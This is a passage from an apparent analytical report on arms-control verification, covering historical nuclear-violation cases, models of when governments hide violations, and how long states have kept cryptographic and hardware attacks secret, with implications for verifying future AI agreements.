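The inspectors had therefore found, without outside help, that the declaration was false. They still did not know how much plutonium it left out, and they needed samples of the waste to find out. American satellite photographs showed two places where North Korea appeared to have buried or disguised waste stores. In February 1993 the United States took the then unusual step of letting the IAEA show the pictures to its board of governors.

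The agency demanded access to both places. North Korea refused, and in March announced it would leave the treaty. The inspectors had caught the false declaration within a year of receiving it, but they never established how much plutonium North Korea had separated.

### A Syrian reactor and an Iranian tunnel

Around 2001 Syria began building a reactor in the desert near the Euphrates, with North Korean help. The outer walls and roof disguised its shape. American analysts had noticed the building by about 2005 but could not tell what it was for. In early 2007 Israel obtained photographs taken inside and shared them with Washington. They showed a reactor much like North Korea's at Yongbyon.

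Israeli aircraft destroyed the building on 6 September 2007. Neither government had told the IAEA about it. The United States disclosed the reactor on 24 April 2008, and officials explained that an earlier announcement might have pushed Syria to retaliate against Israel.

By then Syria had cleared the ruins and put up another building. Inspectors visited in June 2008 and found particles of processed uranium that Syria had not declared. They did not conclude until May 2011 that the destroyed building was very likely a reactor. If they had received the photographs in early 2007, they could have asked to see the building while it was intact, though Syria might well have refused.

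Iran put its Fordow enrichment plant inside a mountain near the city of Qom. Satellite pictures show work on the tunnels by 2006, but Iran later told inspectors that it had decided in the second half of 2007 to put an enrichment plant there. American, British and French intelligence services watched the site for several years because a tunnel can have many uses and they wanted to be sure what this one was for.

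On 21 September 2009 Iran told the IAEA that it was building a second enrichment plant, at Fordow, apparently because it had learned that foreign governments knew. An exile group had been the first to disclose the Natanz plant seven years earlier, but this time the American, British and French governments had already chosen what to say and were preparing to go public. Iran's disclosure forced them to hurry, and their leaders announced the discovery four days later. Inspectors, who had known nothing about the plant, reached it about a month after the announcement.

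| Case | Work began | Outsiders detected it | Public learned of it | From start to detection | From detection to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk radar | About 1980 | Summer 1983 | Summer 1983 | About three years | Weeks |
| North Korean plutonium | 1989 | Second half of 1992 | Early 1993 | About three years | About half a year |
| Syrian reactor | About 2001 | Noticed about 2005, recognised in early 2007 | April 2008 | Four to six years | One to three years |
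| Fordow plant | 2006 or 2007 | Watched for several years, firmly identified by 2009 | September 2009 | Up to three years | Months to more than two years |

The dates for Syria and Fordow are approximate because intelligence services rarely say when they first saw something. In both cases, they spotted the construction well before they understood its purpose. Analysts using satellite images would face the same limitation with a large data centre. Both sites were eventually identified, so these cases probably make detection look faster and more reliable than it is.

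### Sharing intelligence with inspectors

Inspectors caught North Korea's false declaration without intelligence but needed it to find the waste stores. In Syria and at Fordow, they had no lead until governments or the accused state provided information. Carnegie Endowment (2012) traced the IAEA's growing reliance on outside information to the discovery of Iraq's hidden programme in 1991. Most of that information comes from open sources, but some comes from governments.

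Acton (2014) argued in *International Verification and Intelligence* that sharing intelligence with inspectors is critical to effective verification, despite the risks for both sides. Intelligence agencies are more flexible and better at finding the first signs of a secret site, but inspectors can visit the site, because states accept them as legitimate, and confirm or disprove the allegation. Arms control agreements generally permit governments to share intelligence, and Acton thought the practice had become more common, especially during the IAEA's investigation of Iran.

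When an intelligence agency shares information with inspectors, its main risk is that they will reveal how it got the information. The inspectors risk their reputation for independence, particularly if the information is false or reaches the newspapers. In 2012, the Associated Press received a leaked graph connected with the investigation of Iran. The Carnegie Endowment warned that the IAEA's credibility would suffer seriously if it failed to check such material rigorously and handle it carefully.

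Intelligence services can also exploit inspections. In 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used UNSCOM's work in Iraq as cover for eavesdropping on the Iraqi military. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, and the reports made that accusation much harder to dismiss.

### Protecting the source

A government that publishes evidence of a violation also reveals something about how it collected that evidence. A photograph from inside a reactor building shows that someone got in with a camera or gained access to the owner's files. A transcript of a phone call shows which line isn't secure. The violator can then close the leak and, if the source is a person, arrest them.

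In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Carnegie and Carson (2019) argue that governments often want to expose other states' violations but hold back because the evidence would reveal their sources and methods. An international organisation that can keep secrets can ease this problem. It can study the intelligence and act on it, for example by asking to visit a site, without showing it to the accused state or the public. The inspectors may then find evidence of their own that can be made public. Something like this happened in Iraq in 1991, when inspectors photographed the calutron machinery while American officials kept the defector's name secret.

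The two political scientists tested the idea with new data on intelligence disclosures to the IAEA and an analysis of all known cases of nuclear proliferation. They found that when the agency became better at protecting intelligence, governments shared more of it and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell.

The link between secrecy and greater sharing is easy to believe because it follows directly from the dilemma. The fall in suspected facilities is harder to attribute to secrecy, because the IAEA also gained stronger inspection powers after 1991. A count of suspected facilities also omits any that nobody suspects. Carnegie and Carson acknowledge that the arrangement gives governments with good intelligence more influence, because they can choose which violations the inspectors hear about, and that it conflicts with the ideal of international transparency.

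### Keeping quiet to protect the rules

Governments sometimes keep violations secret for reasons other than protecting a source. Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018) that a government may hide another state's violation, even though it supports the rule and could safely prove the breach, because publicity can lead other states to break the rule too. In their "threat mechanism", a neighbour may arm itself because the violation threatens it directly. In their "pessimism mechanism", other states may conclude that cheating is common and does little harm to a state's reputation.

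Their formal model has three players: an enforcer with good intelligence, a possible violator called A, and another member state called B. The game runs as follows:

1. Chance decides whether A would gain a lot or a little from violating the rule.
2. A violates or complies. The enforcer sees A's choice and B does not.
3. If A has violated, chance decides whether the enforcer can impose a heavy or a light punishment.
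4. The enforcer publishes the violation or hides it. It has to show evidence, so it cannot invent one.
5. If the enforcer publishes, A either gives up and escapes punishment or carries on and suffers it.
6. B decides whether to violate the rule itself.

The enforcer wants as many states as possible to comply, and it is slightly worse off if it hides a violation. States A and B weigh the benefit of having nuclear weapons against the benefit of more states following the rule. Each also gains some security from being armed if the other is.

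In the model, the enforcer's choice depends on how B would respond to publicity. If publicity would make A give up, B has no reason to arm and the enforcer should publish. If A would carry on regardless, B would learn for certain from the publicity that it faces an armed rival.

| | A would give up | A would carry on |
|---|---|---|
| B unlikely to follow A | Publish | Publish |
| B likely to follow A | Publish | Hide |

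Hiding works only if B keeps complying when it hears nothing. Let *N* be what B gains from complying, *b* its benefit from having weapons, and *d* the extra security that weapons give it if A is armed. Let *p* be the chance that A has little to gain and so complies, and *q* the chance that the enforcer can punish hard enough to make a violator give up. In the case that the model is about, B complies after silence if

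*p*(*N* − *b*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)(*N* − *b* − *d*) > 0

The first term covers the case where A is honest, and the second the case where A has cheated and the enforcer is hiding it. With the invented values *N* = 5, *b* = 3 and *d* = 4, B gains 2 by complying if A is honest and loses 2 if A is secretly armed. If *p* is 0.7 and *q* is 0.5, there is a 70 per cent chance that A is honest and a 15 per cent chance of a hidden violation. The sum is 1.1, so B complies. If *p* is 0.3 and *q* is 0.2, a hidden violation is more likely than honesty. The sum is about −0.5, so B arms even though nobody has announced a violation.

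Repeatedly hiding violations can damage the rule that the secrecy is meant to protect. Once other states know that the enforcer sometimes hides violations, its silence reassures them less, even when there is nothing to hide. The enforcer can't credibly promise to publish everything, because it will be tempted to break that promise when it next finds a violation it cannot reverse. Carnegie and Carson suggest that an international organisation with less discretion may help, although it would also expose violations that provoke other states to break the rule.

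They compared these predictions with 13 nuclear programmes, drawing heavily on declassified American documents. The United States hid what it knew in five cases: Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and Iraq before 1990. In all five, American officials thought that the state would not give up its programme and that others might follow its example. The United States shared what it knew in the other eight cases. These included South Korea, where officials expected pressure to work, and Brazil, where they expected it to fail but saw little risk of an arms race.

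The documents on Israel are unusually frank. By 1969 American officials had concluded that Israel had a nuclear weapon and that they could not make it disarm. They feared that Arab states would seek Soviet nuclear protection or their own bombs, and that countries further away would refuse to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself." Nixon reached an understanding with Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, that Israel would neither test nor announce a weapon. *The New York Times* reported the American assessment in 1970, but without official confirmation other governments could still treat Israel's nuclear status as uncertain.

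All 13 cases fit the model, though Carnegie and Carson say that other motives would also explain the American silence about Pakistan. This is limited evidence because 13 cases are few, and the same researchers built the theory and judged how each case fitted it. They left out Yugoslavia because important American documents were still secret. Their count of eight publicised violations out of 13 also overstates how much the public learned, because they counted a violation as publicised if American officials told other governments about it privately or leaked it to the press. In the South Korean case, officials did both and avoided openly criticising an ally.

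Some of the five hidden programmes weren't strictly treaty violations, because Israel, India and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Iraq had joined, but American officials still kept quiet about its programme in the 1980s. The model also applies only when a third state doesn't know about the violation. In a treaty with only two members, the side that catches the other cheating can keep the violation secret only from its allies and the public.

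### Did China test a nuclear weapon in June 2020?

On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. According to *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026), this was the first time Washington had directly accused China of violating its obligations under the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Both countries have signed the treaty, but neither has ratified it, and it is not in force.

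On 17 February, DiNanno's colleague Christopher Yeaw said that a seismic station in Kazakhstan, about 720 kilometres from China's Lop Nur test site, had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event. Brumfiel (2026), in *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, quotes him as saying there was "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion". IBTimes UK's *Washington Declassifies Evidence of Chinese Underground Nuclear Blast as Arms Race Fears* reports that in Geneva Yeaw more cautiously called it "a probable explosion", based on comparisons with past explosions and earthquakes.

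China's foreign ministry called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume testing. That suspicion was plausible, because President Trump had announced in October 2025 that American tests would resume "on an equal basis" with other countries. But the accusation could still be true, and China had an obvious motive to deny it.

#### The seismic evidence

On the day of DiNanno's speech, Robert Floyd, head of the treaty's organisation in Vienna, said in a statement published by the CTBTO (2026) that its monitoring network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He said later analysis had not changed this finding. Eleven days later he added that the network had detected two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, at 9:18 GMT.

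Floyd put the network's detection limit at about 500 tonnes of TNT, roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb. Both events were far below that limit. The CTBTO said nobody could assess their cause with confidence from these data alone. Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, finds it unclear why Floyd mentioned the events only in his second statement.

NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors for nuclear tests, also found the signal. Explosions push outwards in all directions and tend to produce strong compression waves, while earthquakes, in which rock slides along a fault, usually produce stronger sideways shear waves. Liang reports that the signal had strong compression waves, as an explosion would. But NORSAR warned that natural earthquakes can look similar, especially when only one station has a good record, and said it could neither confirm nor refute the claim.

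One station also cannot fix a location precisely. Osugi notes that the coordinates Floyd gave are more than 100 kilometres from the test site. The German research institute SWP nevertheless places the event beneath the site. Its paper *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026) treats the second signal as evidence of a nuclear test, because the cavity left by an underground explosion may collapse shortly afterwards. Floyd's locations for the two signals are about 60 kilometres apart, which would be too far for a collapse if they were exact. The locations may be badly wrong, but then they can't support SWP's explanation either.

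#### How large was the explosion, if there was one?

Osugi gives NORSAR's estimate as 3 to 15 tonnes of TNT, and SWP gives the American estimate as 10 tonnes. DiNanno said that China had used decoupling, or setting off a bomb inside a large underground cavity so that less of its energy reaches the surrounding rock. If so, the explosion would have been larger than it looked.

How much larger depends on the cavity. Liang cites a 2012 US National Academies report saying that the best result on record, in salt, reduced the apparent size by a factor of 70. In hard rock the factor would be 20 to 40. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020, using waveform* (Kitov, 2026) gives a factor of only about 5 to 10 for chemical explosions in long, tunnel-like cavities.

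| Where the explosion took place | Reduction in apparent size | True size if it looked like 10 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Tightly packed in rock | None | 10 tonnes |
| Long cavity similar to a tunnel | 5 to 10 times | 50 to 100 tonnes |
| Large cavity in hard rock | 20 to 40 times | 200 to 400 tonnes |
| Large cavity in salt | Up to 70 times | Up to 700 tonnes |

Analysts disagree even about the geology of Lop Nur. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, consider the area suitable for decoupling because it is a salt lake, but Liang says that China's past tests there took place in granite and other rock.

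SWP argues that a yield of 200 to 400 tonnes would be too large for the experiments the treaty allows, which points to a nuclear explosion. But that figure assumes China muffled the explosion, which is part of what the United States has to prove. Without that assumption, the signal could have come from about 10 tonnes of ordinary explosive, which would be legal, or from a small earthquake.

Decoupling is possible. Kitov writes that the Soviet Union once hid a nuclear explosion from every seismic station outside its borders by setting it off in an existing cavity. He also points out that vaporised material may seep to the surface through cracks in hard rock, and these radioactive traces would be much better evidence than a faint tremor. At the time of Osugi's analysis, nobody had announced finding such traces.

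#### Looking again at old data

Kitov reprocessed the network's recordings from 21 to 23 June 2020. His program compares the recordings with the wave patterns of earlier events in the same area, so it can pick out a familiar pattern too faint to stand out from the background. This can lower the detection limit about tenfold compared with a normal detector, which looks for a sudden rise in signal strength.

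Kitov used 76 earlier events as patterns and found 30 small events over the three days, 12 of them on 22 June. Most took place during the day in areas with known activity, which suggested mining and other industry. None stood out as a nuclear test. Kitov knew the date of the alleged test but not the time. The catalogue he describes begins in 2003, seven years after China's last declared test, so his patterns would have been better at detecting local earthquakes and quarry blasts than an explosion in a test tunnel.

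Liang cites experts at an American weapons laboratory who say the network may be able to use patterns from past nuclear tests to detect new explosions as small as a few tonnes at the same site. Proving what caused such a small tremor is harder than detecting it.

Rodgers and Bermudez compared commercial satellite pictures of Lop Nur's northern tunnels from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. They also searched earthquake databases and found only a magnitude 4.1 event about 200 kilometres away, more than an hour after the alleged test. They concluded that the public evidence neither supported nor disproved the accusation. An underground test might leave no mark visible to satellites, and China could have used another part of the site.

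#### Why nobody could settle it

Outsiders would have to establish that the signal came from an explosion, that the explosion was nuclear, and that it involved a self-sustaining chain reaction, which is the US threshold for a violation of the ban. The seismic record moderately supports the first point but provides almost no information about the other two.

Osugi explains that under the treaty, a member could investigate such a dispute by asking China for clarification and then requesting an on-site inspection, in which an international team would search the area for evidence. Neither step is available until the treaty enters into force, which requires nine more ratifications, including those of China and the United States. Even then, a team would arrive years too late to find short-lived radioactive gases from 2020.

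According to PISM (2026), a Polish research institute, the US State Department complained in 2020 that China was blocking the test-ban organisation's access to its seismic sensors. SWP adds that China and Russia declined an invitation from the Biden administration to send observers to the American test site in Nevada. Refusing such offers could mean that a country is hiding a test, or only that it dislikes having foreign observers at a weapons site.

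The US government may have better evidence than it has published. Yeaw declined to tell Brumfiel whether it had any intelligence beyond the seismic readings. If it does, the disclosure dilemma could explain why it has not released it, but a government with no further evidence could also decline to answer. Readers can only decide how far they trust the US government, and after the false claims about Iraq based on Curveball, many will want to see evidence.

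#### Five and a half years of silence

DiNanno described the test five years and seven months after it allegedly took place. Until then, American officials had raised concerns about Chinese testing but had never given a date that outside seismologists could check. In 2019 the State Department said that China had probably carried out several nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments the year before. In a report published in June 2020, the month of the alleged test, it raised concerns about excavation and the use of explosive containment chambers at Lop Nur, according to TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges*.

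The US government has not fully explained the delay. KION reported that a former senior official told CNN the information had since been declassified, so secrecy was at least part of the reason. The Kazakh station's recording is very unlikely to have been the secret, since the station belongs to the international network. American officials may have been protecting other intelligence, or hiding that they had identified this signal and how they interpreted it.

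They may also have become more certain over time. Rodgers and Bermudez point to American experiments with conventional explosives between 2021 and 2023, which were meant to help identify small, muffled nuclear tests. These could have given analysts a better idea of what to look for in the 2020 data.

Politics is another possible reason. DiNanno spoke soon after the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals had expired, and SWP doubts that this was a coincidence. Carnegie and Carson's 2018 model also fits the long silence fairly well, although it concerns states acquiring their first weapons. The United States could not undo a Chinese test, and announcing one might have encouraged others to resume testing. By 2026 Trump had already said the United States would resume testing, so his officials had less reason to protect the ban by keeping quiet.

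Publishing the time of the event had an immediate effect. Kitov, working from the date alone, had not singled out the signal, but NORSAR released its analysis of it two days after Yeaw spoke. It is still hard to tell a small muffled test from other tremors. Floyd said in April that his organisation was "way less confident" below 500 tonnes, according to Rudaw. On 30 September 2026 the United States set off chemical explosives underground to improve its ability to detect low-yield nuclear tests, according to *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (The Straits Times, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes the explosion as an imitation of the kind of test that China is alleged to have hidden.

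## How long have states kept technical attacks secret?

In the best-documented cases, outsiders published a technique between two and 42 years after a government first learned it. The government usually admitted its part many years after that. A technique is harder to keep secret than a photograph of a hidden reactor, because anyone who works on the same problem may think of it too. Statistics on software suggest that outsiders find between a quarter and a half of the flaws in a secret collection within five years. These statistics are a poor guide to hardware, because fewer people study it and manufacturers often can't repair it.

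### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages had to share a secret key beforehand. In 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, wrote an internal report arguing that this was unnecessary. His idea is now called public-key cryptography. Anyone can encrypt a message with a key that the recipient has made public, but only the recipient has the private key that decrypts it.

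Ellis had no practical way of doing this. His colleague Clifford Cocks found one in 1973, using the fact that two large prime numbers are easy to multiply but very hard to recover from their product. In 1974 Malcolm Williamson described another, which lets two people agree on a secret number over a line that anyone can tap. According to O'Reilly, the three men's internal reports date from between 1970 and 1976.

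American academics worked out the same ideas independently of GCHQ. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea and Williamson's method in 1976. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman announced RSA, which is essentially Cocks's method, in 1977. Open research took six years to catch up with Ellis, four with Cocks and two with Williamson.

GCHQ did not acknowledge its work on public-key cryptography until December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died. *Going to war over prime numbers*, in Times Higher Education, reported that GCHQ then put the first of six papers by its staff online, and that Diffie accepted the claim of parallel invention. Diffie had heard rumours of the British work in the early 1980s and had visited Ellis to ask about it, so the secret had leaked slightly, but only after the academics had published. In *UK GCHQ finally declassifies Ellis papers on public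 key crypto*, Henry Baker (2016) alerted a cryptography mailing list to Ellis's original reports, which GCHQ released 46 years after Ellis began writing them.

Public-key cryptography shows how long a state can stay ahead of open research by keeping a discovery secret, although this discovery was not an attack. A small secret group can also miss uses of its own discovery. In *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, Schneier points out that the British never thought of digital signatures, which every attestation now depends on. They were securing a military network, where strangers didn't need to do business with each other.

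### An attack that IBM designed against and never mentioned

A team at IBM developed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) around 1974, and the US government adopted it in 1977. DES scrambles a message in 16 rounds. Each round combines the data with part of the key and passes the result through eight small lookup tables called S-boxes. IBM and the NSA, which had advised on the design, would not explain how they had chosen the S-boxes. Some academics suspected that the tables contained a hidden weakness.

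In 1990 two Israeli academics, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published differential cryptanalysis, a general method for attacking ciphers of this kind. The attacker obtains the encrypted versions of two messages, *X* and *X*′, that differ in a pattern he has chosen. The cipher combines each with the key *K* by an operation written ⊕, which compares two strings of binary digits and gives a 1 wherever they differ. The key then drops out of the difference:

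(*X* ⊕ *K*) ⊕ (*X*′ ⊕ *K*) = *X* ⊕ *X*′

The attacker therefore knows the difference between the two inputs to the S-boxes without knowing the key. An S-box turns some input differences into particular output differences more often than expected by chance. The attacker follows the most likely differences from round to round to predict how the data will differ near the end of encryption. He then tests possible values for part of the key on many pairs of messages, and the right value fits the prediction more often than the wrong ones.

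DES resisted this attack much better than it would have with randomly chosen substitution tables (S-boxes), which strongly suggested that its designers had known about it. One of them, Don Coppersmith, confirmed this shortly before Biham and Shamir finished their book, *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*. The book reports his account that the IBM team knew of the method in 1974, designed the S-boxes to defeat it, and kept it secret for 18 years on grounds of national security.

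Coppersmith later published some of the design rules in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*. He calculated that an attacker would need more than 10¹⁵ bytes (a thousand terabytes) of chosen messages, which made the attack impractical. He also wrote that IBM had stayed silent after talking to the NSA because anyone who read the rules could have worked out the attack, which was effective against many other ciphers, and the United States would have lost an advantage over other countries.

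DES was built to resist differential cryptanalysis, but the attack was kept secret, so other designers did not know to guard against it. In 1987 Japanese researchers published a cipher called FEAL, which turned out to be very weak against the attack. A state would leave a treaty partner similarly exposed if it quietly strengthened its own chips against an attack while the partner went on trusting the ordinary version.

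### Reading a machine's emissions

In 1943 an engineer at Bell Labs was working with an American military cipher machine. Crypto Museum identifies it as a 131-B2, a one-time tape machine, which combined each letter of a message with a random letter from a tape used only once. Nobody can break such a cipher from the enciphered text alone. But an oscilloscope across the laboratory showed a spike each time the machine enciphered a letter, and the engineer found that he could read the original message from these spikes.

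The military was sceptical and challenged Bell to prove the danger. According to Interference Technology's *National Security Agency declassifies report on TEMPEST*, Bell's engineers set up across the street from an Army cryptography centre in New York. They recorded its signals for about an hour and within a few hours had recovered roughly three-quarters of the text. They did not have to break the cipher, and neither did the attackers of secure enclaves some 80 years later.

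According to the NSA's own history, the problem was largely forgotten after the war, until the CIA rediscovered it in 1951. Other governments found it too. Around 1960 British intelligence wanted to know whether France would block Britain's entry to the European Economic Community, but couldn't break the French diplomatic cipher. Peter Wright, a scientist at MI5, noticed a faint second signal in the coded traffic, and his team used it to recover the uncoded messages. The NSA's history also mentions strict Soviet limits, published in 1954, on radio interference from communications equipment, which suggests that the Soviets knew as well.

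Several rival governments discovered the same weakness, and none of them explained it to the public. In 1967 Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, listed radiation among the weak points of computer systems, but only as a general warning. An outsider first demonstrated the method openly in 1985, 42 years after the weakness was first discovered. Wim van Eck, an engineer at the Dutch telephone company, published a paper showing that someone with a television set and a little extra equipment could read a computer screen from a distance.

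The NSA wrote its history in 1972 and declassified it in April 2008. Information Security News noted that the Bell discovery was about ten years earlier than outside researchers had supposed. Before the release, any outside estimate of how long governments had kept this secret would have been about a decade too short.

| Discovery | Known in secret | Outsiders published it | State or insider confirmed it | Years until publication | Years until confirmation |
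|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key cryptography | 1970 | 1976 | 1997 | 6 | 27 |
| Cocks's method (RSA) | 1973 | 1977 | 1997 | 4 | 24 |
| Williamson's method | 1974 | 1976 | 1997 | 2 | 23 |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 | 1990 | About 1992 | 16 | 18 |
| Reading equipment emissions | 1943 | 1985 | 2008 | 42 | 65 |

Outsiders rediscovered every technique in the table before an insider confirmed it. A verifier relying on governments to declassify their methods would have waited at least 18 years.

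In 2016 and 2017 an unidentified group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from the NSA. Former officials said the agency had used one of them, EternalBlue, for more than five years. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, note that the leak included five serious flaws, and that others had already found only one of them in use. They warn against drawing strong conclusions from that, because nobody outside the agency knows how large its full collection was.

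### Attacks that victims were able to capture

The makers of Flame, a spying program discovered on computers in the Middle East in May 2012, disguised it as a Microsoft security update, which required them to forge a digital signature. A signer signs a short fingerprint of a document, produced by a published formula, rather than the whole document. The formula in this case was MD5, which was old and had known weaknesses. An attacker who can construct two documents with the same MD5 fingerprint can get a harmless one signed and copy the signature to the other.

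Marc Stevens, of the Dutch research institute CWI, had helped develop such an attack in public. In 2008 he and his colleagues used it to forge the credentials of an authority that vouches for websites, and they released details in June 2009. CWI announced that Flame used a new variant, although Stevens had expected to find a copy of the published attack. He thought the variant's makers had probably begun developing it before June 2009, according to eWeek's *Flame Malware's Forged Certificate Suggests Nation-State Effort*. Flame's forged certificate was dated February 2010, so the variant stayed secret for at least two years.

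Stevens could learn this because the forged certificate was on the victims' computers. The attack works by introducing small, carefully chosen differences between two documents, which leave a recognisable pattern. He had written software that detects the pattern even when only one of the two documents survives. Fillinger and Stevens, in *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware*, then deduced much more about the technique from that single example.

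Governments were not far ahead of academics in this case, because the public already knew that MD5 was unsafe. Publishing a flaw protects a verifier only if someone then replaces the faulty part, and Microsoft had left MD5 in use in one of its services.

Operation Triangulation, a campaign against iPhones, became public in June 2023. The attackers sent an iMessage with an attachment that the phone processed without showing its owner anything. Staff at Kaspersky, a Russian security company, noticed the campaign while monitoring traffic on their own office Wi-Fi (Paganini, 2023, *Operation Triangulation attacks relied on an undocumented hardware feature*). Their colleagues' phones were among those infected. They intercepted the traffic between those phones and the attackers' servers and collected the attack piece by piece.

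The attack chained together four unknown flaws, one of which involved the chip. Recent iPhones have a hardware barrier that should protect the most sensitive memory even from an attacker who controls the operating system. The attackers got past it by writing the data, its destination and a short check value to hardware registers (small storage locations built into the chip) that Apple's own software didn't use. Kaspersky's researchers published the mechanism on the company's research site, Securelist, in December 2023 but admitted that they didn't fully understand it. They guessed that Apple's engineers or its factories had used the registers for testing.

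How the attackers learned of an undocumented iPhone hardware feature is still unknown. BGR's *Most Sophisticated iPhone Attack Ever Used A Hidden Hardware Feature* reports that Russian officials blamed the NSA without offering evidence, and that Kaspersky could not attribute the attack to anyone. Kaspersky's technical findings are better supported, since Apple fixed the flaws it reported. The campaign had probably run since 2019, according to SiliconANGLE (2023). If so, it went undiscovered for about four years, though the attackers may have started using the hardware feature later.

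Flame and Triangulation became public because the attackers had to put their code on other people's machines. A prover that cheats on an AI agreement would attack chips in its own data centre, so no victim would have a copy of the attack to examine, and the verifier would receive only a signed attestation. An attestation signed with a genuine key extracted from a chip wouldn't contain a telltale pattern like the one in Flame's certificate.

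### How often do outsiders find a secret flaw?

Famous cases aren't enough to estimate a rate, because people remember the unusual ones. Researchers need a whole collection of secret flaws, including those that nobody else ever found. RAND researchers Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied such a collection in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*. It contained 207 exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw, from a single group of developers whom they code-named BUSBY. The flaws were zero-days, meaning that no public fix existed when the group found them. The records covered 2002 to 2016.

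For each exploit, they checked whether anyone outside the group had since made the flaw public. They then used a method from medical research on patients' survival to estimate how long a flaw stays secret. If a flaw was still secret in 2016, the method counts the years it had stayed secret so far, without assuming when that would end. This part of the study used 127 exploits whose starting date and fate were clear.

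The flaws had an average life of 6.9 years, with an uncertainty range of 5.4 to 8.8 years. A quarter of the flaws became public within 18 months, half within about five years and three-quarters within nine and a half. Ablon and Bogart found no statistically significant predictor of a long life among the features they tested, such as the operating system or the type of error, though they note that their sample may have been too small to show one.

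They also asked what share of a collection outsiders would expose in a year if its owner threw out the dead exploits annually. The typical figure was about 5.7 per cent. If the same rate applies every year, the chance that outsiders have found a given flaw after *n* years is

1 − (1 − 0.057)ⁿ

This gives about 25 per cent after five years and 44 per cent after ten, so a state could expect to keep more than half of its secret flaws for a decade.

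But these results don't agree with the same study's survival estimate, in which half the flaws were public after about five years. If flaws last 6.9 years on average and the risk of discovery is constant, outsiders find about 13.5 per cent of the remaining flaws each year.

| Years since the secret discovery | Found by outsiders at 5.7% a year | Found by outsiders if the average life is 6.9 years |
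|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 14% |
| 5 | 25% | 52% |
| 10 | 44% | 77% |

The two figures probably differ partly because they were calculated differently. The 5.7 per cent is a median across yearly periods, so a few years with many discoveries hardly affect it, and the yearly count includes exploits whose fate was unclear. The survival estimate excludes those exploits and follows each flaw from the day the developers found it. This is closer to what a verifier wants to know, but the estimate rests on fewer cases. Quoting only the lower figure makes secrets look safer than the study as a whole suggests.

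Herr and colleagues instead gathered records of more than 2,600 reported flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. They counted how often two finders had reported the same flaw. Overall, 12.7 per cent of the flaws had a second finder, with 10.8 per cent for Chrome and 21.9 per cent for Android. An earlier study by Andy Ozment, based on Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004, found just under 8 per cent.

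The team corrected its first version, which gave rates about three percentage points higher for the two browsers. Some of Chrome's apparent rediscoveries were repeat reports from Google's automatic testing system or from the same person. The revised count includes only reports from different parties, though Google's testing system can still be one of them.

The 12.7 per cent cannot be compared directly with RAND's 5.7 per cent. RAND's figure is a yearly rate for flaws that their finders kept secret, while the 12.7 per cent is the share of reported flaws that ever had a second finder. Manufacturers normally repair a reported flaw, which leaves others little time to find it. In Chrome and Android, more than 60 per cent of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. The final share would presumably have been higher if nobody had repaired the flaws. But the flaws that people report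 to a browser maker may be easier to find than those a government would choose to keep.

Discoveries also come in clusters. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, went unnoticed for more than two years before a Google engineer and a Finnish security firm found it within days of each other. Several university teams found the same enclave flaws just as close together. A constant yearly rate of discovery doesn't capture this clustering. A state's secret may be safe for years and then lose most of its value in a month, once researchers start studying that part of the system.

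Both studies were meant to inform a debate about whether the US government should tell software makers about the flaws it finds. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* objected that RAND had measured how often secret flaws become public, whereas critics of the government want to know how often US adversaries find them in secret. RAND's measure suits arms control better, because a verifier wants to know whether somebody will publish the prover's secret. A third state that found the same flaw and kept quiet would not help the verifier.

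### Why hardware secrets may last longer

Ablon and Bogart warn that their results apply only to similar collections, and that BUSBY's collection may not represent every kind of product, including hardware. Some differences between hardware and software would make a secret attack on a chip last longer. Thousands of people search popular browsers for flaws, using programs that try millions of inputs a day. Far fewer have the equipment and skill to attack a processor physically, and hardly anyone outside government could practise on a device built specially for a treaty.

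Some of BUSBY's exploits also stopped working because programmers had rewritten the code for other reasons, without noticing the flaw. A chip's circuits, by contrast, don't change after it leaves the factory, so an attack on them can remain useful for as long as the chip is in service. The prover can also use such an attack in private, which the makers of Flame could not do with theirs.

The enclave attacks, by contrast, suggest that a secret attack on a commercial server chip may not stay secret as long as the RAND average, because academics study these chips so closely. If an AI agreement relied on the same processors that cloud companies buy, a rate like those in the software studies might be a reasonable first guess. That rate would be far too optimistic for a purpose-built device that outsiders can't obtain. The emissions case, the only one in the table that concerns a physical attack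 on equipment, stayed secret by far the longest.

### The secrets still missing from the list

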